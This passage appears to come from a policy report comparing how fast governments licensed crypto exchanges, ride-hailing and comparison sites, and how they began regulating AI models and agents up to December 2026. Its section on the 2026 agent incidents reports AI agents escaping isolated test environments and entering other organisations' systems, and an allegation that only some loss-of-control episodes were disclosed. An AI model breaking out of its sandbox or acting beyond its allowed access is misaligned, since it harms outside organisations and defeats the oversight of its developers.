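Rulemaking procedure does not explain why the United States has no federal conduct licence for crypto exchanges. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules that had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In a letter to the White House budget office, Towns (2009) cited averages from the same review of about seven years at the FDA, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency, and one at the SEC, which would license exchanges trading securities.

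Governments can also make rules quickly. Agencies finished 61 major rules under the Dodd-Frank Act on finance and the Affordable Care Act within about two years of Congress passing the laws. A GAO review found that agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35 per cent of major rules published from 2003 to 2010.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated that EU laws passed between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if the institutions agreed at first reading and 39 months if they needed a second. The second Payment Services Directive took 28 months and MiCA took 32. Even if the EU had passed MiCA in 17 months, exchanges would have waited more than 13 years for a conduct licence.

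### Laws that already exist or are on the way

Regulators moved faster when an existing legal definition fit a new business, because they only had to interpret it. Robo-advisers and crypto exchanges both appeared in 2010, and the SEC had a claim to license both. Robo-advisers clearly fit the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and registered before they took on customers. The SEC first asserted its claim over some crypto platforms in 2017 and never got a final court ruling on it.

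Those two trades differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one trade is more convincing. American exchanges fell under money-transmitter rules within 18 months of the first exchange opening, at least in legal theory, but in late 2026 they still had no federal conduct licence. The firms and the country were the same, but the money-transmitter rules covered "value that substitutes for currency", while the conduct rules depended on whether a coin was a security. Ride-hailing shows the same pattern across countries. London's 1998 minicab law covered anyone taking bookings, so Uber had a licence before it opened there, while Singapore took more than seven years to write a law for the same service.

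The effect is partly true by definition, because the lag is always zero when the duty predates the business. A lag of zero is also weak evidence of enforcement, since Square started operating without a license. An old rule that fits a new business loosely can fail in court later, as when a German court rejected BaFin's classification of bitcoin as a financial instrument.

Licensing can also come faster when officials are already rewriting a law for other reasons, because the new definitions may cover businesses the drafters weren't thinking of. British comparison sites are the best test, because the business and the country were the same. The EU was already revising its rules for insurance brokers, and sites that compared insurance needed a licence within about three years. Energy comparison sites do not yet need one.

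A scheduled law speeds up licensing only if its wording is broad enough to cover the new intermediary. The EU adopted its first Payment Services Directive in 2007, about two years after the payment initiation service Sofort opened, but the EU did not cover payment initiation until the second directive.

### Regulators who can act alone

A regulator with wide powers can license a new kind of business without waiting for new legislation. California's utilities commission created its ride-hailing permit under statutes it already administered. Ofgem, by contrast, needs an Act of Parliament to license energy brokers, and the FCA needs an order from ministers to license a new activity.

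In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech (2026), a professor of financial law, argues that rules should follow economic substance, so that officials can treat activities with the same risks alike without waiting for new statutes. Paech bases this argument on the years before 2008, when about $60 trillion of bank-like business grew up almost entirely outside supervisors' view.

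Regulators with the power to act may still delay. China's central bank could issue its payment rules without a new statute, but it left its draft unfinished for five years. New York's financial regulator wrote the BitLicense under its own authority, but took three years and eight months to announce the idea. Regulators can also use their discretion to loosen rules. Dubal, in *Rule-Making as Structural Violence*, describes the Californian decisions of 2012 to 2014 as a refusal to enforce taxi law, followed by a new category that suited the companies. On that view, the state commission acted fast because it was yielding to the companies.

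### Public failures

The collapse of the exchange Mt. Gox does not seem to explain, on its own, why some regulators moved faster than others. A scandal or disaster that puts a neglected problem in front of legislators, which political scientists call a focusing event, should shorten the wait. Japan passed its licensing law two years and three months after Mt. Gox went bankrupt, but only after the G7 and the FATF had asked for regulation. Mt. Gox had customers around the world, and its collapse was equally visible in Brussels, London and Washington, yet the EU and the UK took more than four years to adopt even a registration duty. New York had announced its licence before the collapse.

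Regulators and legislators seem to respond faster to failures where a law or a bill already exists. Japan tightened its existing statute the year after the Coincheck theft, and the SEC responded to the flash crash in five weeks. *After Disaster*, Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, found a similar pattern. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results.

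Birkland chose well-known disasters, while *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) used a stricter design. It covered 20,409 firearm bills, 3,199 of which became law, in the 50 American states between 1990 and 2014, and compared states before and after a mass shooting with states that had not had one. The timing of a shooting is close to random, so this comparison comes nearer to measuring a cause than most research on the subject.

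One shooting led to about 15 per cent more firearm bills in that state the next year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun control, but in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened it roughly doubled. The focusing event therefore drew attention to gun policy, and the party in power determined the response.

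The null result on tightening is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could classify only 37 per cent of the enacted laws as tightening or loosening. The people coding the laws often disagreed. The design also misses any response that happens across the whole country at once. Guns divide American parties far more than payment licences do, so the result may not carry over to intermediaries. It is still a good reason to distrust accounts that credit a law entirely to the scandal before it. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that floods of information and political polarisation have since further weakened the effect of such events, using the Covid pandemic as its example.

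### Complaints from incumbents, and requests from newcomers

Established firms know the licensing rules and lose money when newcomers avoid them, so they have reason to alert officials. British insurance brokers' complaints preceded the FSA's 2008 review of comparison sites, and Barcelona's taxi drivers brought the EU court case against Uber. Both drew official attention, but neither created a licensing requirement.

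Incumbents also don't reliably get what they ask for. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that taxi interests only somewhat limited the acceptance of ride-hailing in big American cities. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, argue that the outcome depended on how secure local politicians were. According to UCSB's *Citywide Ridesharing Bans Not So Random After All*, they found that cities were more likely to ban the service the longer their mayor had been in office, although the study could not prove causation. Their explanation is that established mayors cared less about public opinion and more about local businesses such as taxi firms.

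Requests from the newcomers themselves have succeeded more often. Ride-hailing companies drafted the kind of state laws they wanted, and 49 states passed laws, though these often required little of the companies.

Industry support isn't enough to pass a law, however, as the crypto industry has learned in Congress. Oregon was close to a statewide ride-hailing law when the press revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city regulators and show them cars that didn't exist. According to Mobility Lab, the revelation effectively killed the bill. Here a public failure slowed legislation because the pending law would have favoured Uber.

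### Copying between jurisdictions

Copying an existing rule saves a legislature drafting work and gives it some evidence that the rule is workable. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) used 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020 to measure how strongly American states follow one another. They modelled the chance that a state without a policy would adopt it in a given year, based on which similar states already had it. They scored each kind of similarity from −1, when similar states had adopted far less often than chance would predict, to +1, when they had done so far more often.

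In the 2010s the coefficient was 0.42 for geographical neighbours, 0.48 for states with similar presidential votes, and 0.64 for states under the same party's full control. Moving a score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by e raised to the coefficient, or about 1.9 for party control. That would raise the typical yearly chance of adoption from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. In the early decades the typical chance was 3 per cent.

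Ride-hailing rules spread several times faster than that, with states adopting them at an average rate of 27 per cent a year. Ordinary imitation is too weak to explain this speed, which suggests that the companies were responsible, since they were promoting similar bills in many states at once. Borkholder and colleagues also trace links between the industry and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model bills. The BitLicense, which had no such sponsors, had few imitators.

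DellaVigna and Kim caution that their estimates describe patterns and do not establish causes. Neighbouring states may adopt the same law because they learn from each other, or because they share a problem or a lobbyist. Mallinson (2021), in *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, pooled 507 statistical models from 185 articles and confirmed that adoption by neighbours makes a state more likely to follow. Mallinson also found signs that researchers leave null results unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller than the published estimates.

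The influence of neighbouring states may also depend on how far a policy has spread. *Policy Innovation Adoption Across the Diffusion Life Course*, which covers 566 policies, found that neighbours matter early on and that ideological similarity matters throughout. The pattern may differ for new subjects. *Regulating AI in State Governments* found that state laws on AI security were linked to economic capacity and professional institutions, but not to geography. For policies in general, by contrast, DellaVigna and Kim found that neighbours mattered and that richer and larger states were no quicker to adopt.

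Regulators copy each other's rules much more reliably when they have to. An EU directive gives every member state the same deadline, as one did for registering crypto exchanges. Directives also hold countries back, because a government that expects one has less reason to write its own law first.

### What lengthened the wait

Disputes between the SEC and the CFTC, which each regulate part of the crypto market, are a common explanation for the American delay and may have prolonged it, but a country can wait as long without such a split. Britain has a single conduct regulator for finance, and its conduct licence for crypto will still arrive more than 17 years after the first exchange opened.

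Federal systems can both speed up and slow down regulation. At least one of 50 legislatures is likely to act early, and a state can try out a rule that Congress would never pass. But the last state may act years after the first, as ride-hailing in Oregon showed, and meanwhile a firm faces rules that differ from state to state.

The effect of a deregulatory government depends on who wants the rule. In 2025 the SEC's new leadership dropped the Coinbase lawsuit and the proposal on predictive software, but Congress also passed the GENIUS Act for stablecoins that year. States with greater regulatory freedom were also quicker to legalise ride-hailing. In Mallinson's pooled results, Republican control and divided government both made states less likely to adopt regulatory policies. DellaVigna and Kim found that, since 2000, states that moved from divided government to one-party control became more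 likely to pass laws aligned with that party, but no more or less likely to pass bipartisan laws, so licensing rules that both parties can accept should depend less on election results.

When a business spans several sectors, the part that no regulator supervises waits longest for licensing. Partial regulation can even reduce the pressure to regulate the rest, as it seems to have done for household energy comparison and perhaps for crypto exchanges once they had to register. The evidence is thin, though, because the energy case is also used to show that licensing comes sooner when a relevant law is already scheduled. Energy comparison may have waited because the business crossed sectors, or because no energy statute was under revision.

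### What five cases cannot separate

The whole record has this ambiguity because there are eleven candidate factors and only five businesses. With five observations, a statistical model can estimate an average and at most four effects. If it estimates all four, it will fit the data perfectly whether or not any of them is real.

Several factors also occurred together. When a new business fits an old category, the regulator can nearly always act without new legislation, so it is unclear from the robo-adviser case which of the two mattered. Japan had a domestic failure and international pressure within 16 months of each other. In the American states, ride-hailing companies wanted a law, supplied a model bill and dealt with legislatures that already regulated insurance. Three of the five businesses opened in 2010, so anything peculiar to the following decade affects most of the sample.

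Because all five businesses ended up facing a licence duty, the record also provides little evidence about scandals, complaints or lobbying campaigns that did not lead to licensing. Unfinished cases can also mislead. Mallinson and Jansa studied 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, and showed that key results depended on how far the policies had spread when a researcher examined them.

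Comparisons that hold the business or the country constant avoid some of these problems, so the grades below give them the most weight. "Strong" means at least two such comparisons agree and no case clearly contradicts them. "Moderate" means the evidence leans one way despite a clear counterexample. "Weak" means the support comes from one case, or the contrary evidence is about as good.

| Factor | Expected effect | Support | What limits the grade |
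|---|---|---|---|
| Existing category fits | Faster | Strong | Partly true by definition; says little about enforcement |
| Law already scheduled | Faster | Moderate | The 2007 payments directive missed Sofort |
| Regulator can act alone | Faster | Moderate | China's five-year draft |
| Firms want legal status | Faster | Moderate | Crypto in Congress; Oregon |
| Copying | Faster | Moderate | The BitLicense; much stronger where a directive compels it |
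| Public failure | Faster | Weak | Most governments did not follow Japan; no measured effect on stricter gun laws |
| Incumbents complain | Faster | Weak | Prompted official attention, not licence duties |
| Deregulatory government | Slower | Moderate | Faster where the industry wants the rule |
| Business spans sectors | Slower | Weak | Rests mainly on energy comparison |
| Federal system | Slower | Weak | Quickens the first rule and delays the last |
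| Disputes between agencies | Slower | Weak | Britain was as slow without them |

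## AI law in general, from 2021 to December 2026

Governments have also been writing laws about AI itself. These laws apply to companies that develop or use AI models, whatever the models do, and they mostly have no special rules for agents that shop, pay or give advice for consumers. The delays below are measured from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Businesses had been able to buy access to OpenAI's language models without a waiting list since November 2021, and measuring from then would add a year to each delay.

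Most of these laws make companies publish documents, assess risks or report incidents, rather than obtain a licence. The tables therefore give the date the main duty begins. China is the only case where that duty works much like a licence.

### China's approval system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, published draft Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 11 April 2023. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final text on 10 July. It took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release.

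The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. This is formally only a filing, but in practice companies wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after the CAC cleared a first group of services. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services.

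The CAC moved quickly partly because it could issue rules without the legislature and had already built most of the system. It had required filings for recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Five days before ChatGPT's release, it adopted rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images and sound made by AI. Those rules covered question-and-answer software, so China's first duties on chatbots took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release. China's central bank could also act alone, yet it took almost six years to license Alipay. The CAC had a stronger motive, since a chatbot can produce political content that the Chinese government forbids.

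The CAC's April draft was stricter than the final July text. It would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the July text requires them to take effective measures to improve it.

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and Baidu had let only invited users try Ernie Bot since March 2023. So Chinese companies spent some months waiting for permission, which is regulatory delay in Branwen's terms. The lag is zero if measured from when a Chinese chatbot opened to the whole public.

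### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by use, classing some, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, as "high-risk". It had no rules for models that could do almost anything. The EU's governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after that release, and included a limited provision on general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added fuller rules in June 2023. Parliament and the governments reached a deal that December and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to the summary accompanying the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

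A law already in preparation came to cover a new kind of business, as had happened with British comparison sites in 2002. Legislators did not notice Sofort before they adopted the 2007 payments directive, but they could hardly have missed ChatGPT, which appeared while they could still change their draft AI law.

The Act applies in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out.

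| Date | What begins | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some practices | 2 years 2 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement for general-purpose models; duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 3 years 8 months |
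| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 4 years |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 5 years |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | 5 years 8 months |

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, which is the closest the rules for models come to requiring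 registration.

The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching these duties during the first year. Under the amended text in the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the penalty rules took effect in August 2025, but Article 101, which allows those fines, did not take effect until August 2026.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by amending the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. The preamble of the European Union's *Digital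 Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The EU took three years and three months to bring the Act into force and eight months to delay part of it. Using the start dates in the 2024 text would understate the regulatory lag for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

For payment initiation and crypto licences, most of the wait came before anyone proposed a rule. The AI Act was proposed before the product appeared, and the wait came afterwards. Legislators took three years and two months to adopt the Act, more than twice the 17-month average for EU laws agreed at first reading, and the high-risk duties will begin almost three and a half years after adoption.

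Italy's data protection authority responded much sooner under an older law, the EU's data protection regulation, which had applied since 2018. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

### American states, and no general federal law

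Utah passed the first state law aimed at generative AI in March 2024. The law took effect that May and required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then postponed it before it took effect.

California took longer to regulate the largest developers. Its governor vetoed a safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which is due to take effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that wrote the BitLicense. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

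In October 2023 President Biden used a 1950 law on defence production to order the developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. If the lag is measured to the first rule, the United States acted within 11 months, but the order lasted only about 15 months. Congress has since passed narrow laws, such as one in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, but no general law on AI models.

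The UK has not passed one either. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, notes that British regulators consider their existing rulebooks broad enough for now.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Official position | Rule adopted | Main duty begins | First approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public chatbots | April 2023 draft (4 months) | July 2023 (7 months) | August 2023 (8½ months) | August 2023 (9 months) |
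| EU, general-purpose models | December 2022, governments' position (6 days) | June 2024 (1 year 6 months) | August 2025 (2 years 8 months) | None needed |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 proposal (19 months early) | June 2024 (1 year 6 months) | December 2027, expected (5 years) | None before December 2027 |
| Utah, disclosure of AI | Early 2024 bill (just over 1 year) | March 2024 (1 year 3 months) | May 2024 (1 year 5 months) | None needed |
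| California, largest developers | Early 2024 bill (just over 1 year) | September 2025 (2 years 10 months) | January 2026 (3 years 1 month) | None needed |
| US federal, general law on models | April 2023, agencies' statement that existing law applies (5 months) | None by December 2026 | None by December 2026 (at least 4 years) | None |
| UK, general law on models | March 2023 policy paper (4 months) | None by December 2026 | None by December 2026 (at least 4 years) | None |

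China's delay of 8½ months is shorter than those for the older intermediaries, which ranged from 18 months to three years in the four cases where the first duty began after launch. The EU's delay for general-purpose models is close to its two and a half years for electronic money. If only licence duties counted, only China's rule and perhaps the EU's notification rule would remain, and both American states would be censored, meaning that no such duty had begun by the end of the period.

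### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped an environment meant to be isolated and entered another company's systems. Anthropic, a rival developer, also disclosed that its agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The day counts below start from OpenAI's disclosure because officials could not have reacted to an intrusion they did not know about. The intrusion happened earlier that month, so counting from it would add at most three weeks.

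| Response | Law | Date | Days since 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Existing state law | 30 September | 71 |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents from both companies | Existing consumer protection law | 14 October | 85 |
| The press reports an EU inquiry into both companies | AI Act | 14 October | 85 |
| The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Existing consumer protection law | 26 October | 97 |
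| California sues OpenAI | Existing state law | 16 November | 118 |
| The Commission opens formal investigations (reported plan) | AI Act | December 2026 or January 2027 | 138 to 194 |

California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He is asking the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. Such an order could bind OpenAI much as licence conditions would, but it would not bind other developers. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unfair practice, so the state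 can use it to enforce duties in newer statutes.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the incidents, alleging that the company had hidden the risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The July disclosure may therefore have strengthened California's case without being the only reason it sued.

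The FTC also used its existing powers to demand evidence from two AI companies before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing material, because it would argue in a lawsuit that a company had deceived or harmed consumers. Twelve days later, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported the demands for testimony. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

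The EU is the only one of the three relying on a law written for AI. The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and by 6 December it had confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, which for a large developer would far exceed what California is seeking for any single violation.

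The Act may not cover the incidents, however, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the episodes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but the lawyers in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) doubt that the Act extends that far. Similar doubts arose over the SEC's claim to authority over crypto exchanges.

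The older laws led to a lawsuit in 118 days, while the new one had not led to a formal investigation after 138 days. This is too little evidence to call new law slower, because the Commission was using its powers for the first time. None of the three responses needed a new statute, which fits the earlier pattern of quicker reactions to failures where a law already exists.

Measuring response times from disclosure also makes officials look quick if companies disclose late or not at all. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and had made only 27 of those incidents public.

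### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress did not enact a law in response to the incidents before the elections of 3 November 2026, although members of both parties were working on several proposals.

In June, before the incidents, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would require audits of four leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

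Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This would be weaker than a licensing requirement, because a company could release a model unless officials objected, rather than having to wait for their approval. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by mid-September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

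Two other proposals were narrower:

- On 24 September four senators, two from each party, announced a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies (Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, had the details first).
- Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act without a vote on 29 September. One objection is enough to stop such a request, and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office in Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

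The Senate had had ten weeks since OpenAI's disclosure to hear about the incidents. It is hard to say how much the incidents changed, because the House draft and some of the state laws already existed, and the approaching elections left little time for any bill.

Much of the disagreement is over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the House draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so developers would face one set of rules. A safety group quoted in Roll Call thought the House version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI to justify freezing state laws.

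The states have resisted federal attempts to override their AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea returned in a defence bill that November, California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December 2025 he joined 23 attorneys general in opposing an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, to use its own powers to override state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

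Ride-hailing companies won a similar fight when state legislatures took the power to regulate them away from cities. Most of those state laws replaced the city rules they cancelled with a permit. A federal law could likewise replace state duties with stronger ones, or it could cancel them and put little in their place. If little replaced them, a developer in California would have had a duty that began in January 2026 and then ended, as happened with Biden's order.

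Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again, and Cruz's party will lose the chair of the Senate committee that handles much of this legislation. Trump opposes robust regulation of AI, and a new law would still need his signature unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto.

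## AI agents that shop, pay and advise, from 2023 to December 2026

Laws about AI models mostly don't settle whether a business needs a licence to arrange a deal for someone else. AI agents raise that question again, because a user can ask an agent to find, order and pay for a washing machine, and the company behind the agent can argue, as PayPal and Uber did, that it only supplies software. By December 2026 neither the UK nor the United States had created a licence specifically for AI agents, but British regulators had warned that an agent doing certain financial tasks may need an existing licence.

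### Four possible starting dates

Agents have at least four candidate emergence dates.

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. The free program, which people ran on their own computers, used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to break a goal into steps and tried to carry them out, but it often got stuck. Its release suits Branwen's approach, which counts from when a technology became feasible. But nobody sold Auto-GPT as a service, so a regulator would have had no firm to license.

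Perplexity, an AI search company, began letting American subscribers buy products inside its app on 18 November 2024. Users saved a card and an address and picked a product from the search results, and Perplexity placed the order. The service resembled a price comparison site with a checkout.

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, at first only to Americans on its $200-a-month plan. British subscribers got it about a month later. Operator used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It handed control back to the user for passwords and card details, and asked for approval before placing an order.

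OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, starting with American buyers and sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. ChatGPT passed the order and payment details to the seller, who charged the buyer and paid OpenAI a fee.

| Clock starts at | Joint paper by UK regulators, March 2026 | Joint statement on existing law, October 2026 | No UK rule for agents, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
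| Auto-GPT, March 2023 | 3 years | 3 years 7 months | At least 3 years 8 months |
| Perplexity's checkout, November 2024 | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 11 months | At least 2 years |
| Operator, January 2025 | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 9 months | At least 1 year 10 months |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | 6 months | 1 year 1 month | At least 1 year 2 months |

Operator is the best starting point for measuring the wait, because it was a commercial service that took actions on almost any website for a member of the public. Starting from Perplexity's checkout would add only two months, while starting from Auto-GPT would double the wait. A program that only answers questions is not an agent, which rules out ChatGPT, although it had been answering questions about money since November 2022.

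### Britain's regulators take a position

The FCA began with the view that its existing rules were enough for AI, and its website states that it does not plan extra ones. In December 2025, when British banks were testing agents for their customers, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that it would use its rules on senior managers' responsibility and on customers' interests, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Those rules bind firms that already have a licence, so they did not settle what licence, if any, a technology company needed.

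The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026. Its members are the FCA, the CMA, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). They published the paper to prompt debate, and it set no requirements. According to the law firm Ashurst, it ranked AI systems on five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The regulators considered the top two largely theoretical.

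The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official who was about to leave, to examine how AI could change personal finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), known as the Mills Review, drew on 140 written submissions and came out in July 2026. It also used a five-step scale, but its steps describe the human's role, not the machine's. On the lowest step, the person is an "operator" who uses AI as a tool, and on the second, the person is a "collaborator". In the March paper, "collaborator" meant a nearly independent machine. Two official British papers published four months apart therefore used the same words with almost opposite meanings, which would matter if a future rule applied above a certain level of autonomy.

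Mills found the activity-based perimeter "broadly sound". A firm that uses AI to advise, arrange deals or promote products faces the same tests as a firm that uses people. But Mills also described how general-purpose chatbots could escape those tests:

- A chatbot can shape what people decide about their money without clearly carrying on a regulated activity.
- Licensed firms must follow conduct rules, while technology companies with similar influence may not have to.
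- Subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement could turn a chatbot into something like a broker before regulators adapt.

Financial advice shows the difficulty best. In the UK, a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances generally needs a licence, while general guidance does not. A newer regime, targeted support, lets licensed firms make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. A general-purpose chatbot can tailor its answer to everything a user has typed. Licensed firms told Mills that they could not offer the same personal service. British insurance brokers made a similar complaint about comparison sites.

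Consumers may not notice the boundary. In the review's survey, about 26 per cent of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few knew that formal routes to compensation would not apply. One adult in five was open to letting AI make decisions for them.

Mills recommended that within three to six months, by January 2027 at the latest, the FCA review general-purpose AI that falls outside its regulatory perimeter. The review would cover how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether the tests for advising, arranging and acting "by way of business" work in a conversation. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or make no changes.

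One of the tools Mills suggested is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring an activity under FCA rules without requiring the firms that carry it on to be fully authorised. If the Treasury used it for agents, firms would have binding duties but would not need a licence. A count of licences would miss this change, and the case would stay censored.

The review found the perimeter sound, but it also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers over critical technology suppliers and direct powers under consumer and digital markets law. In an interview with the Financial Times, reported in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, Mills also urged the government to examine whether the use of models like ChatGPT should fall under financial rules. These requests are consistent with the finding if the list of regulated activities is right for now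 but the most influential companies carry out none of those activities. Jonathan Herbst, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, read the review as raising the question without proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

Mills notes that the government had recently listed agentic payments, which an AI agent starts or completes for someone, among its measures for growth and innovation in finance. Growth is a reason to make such payments easier, but the listing does not commit the Treasury to licensing the firms involved.

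### From an October plan to a November warning

In October 2026 the FCA moved from studying agents to planning for them. On 19 October it published a speech by Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Its planned framework for agentic finance covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA was also incorporating six of the seven Mills recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

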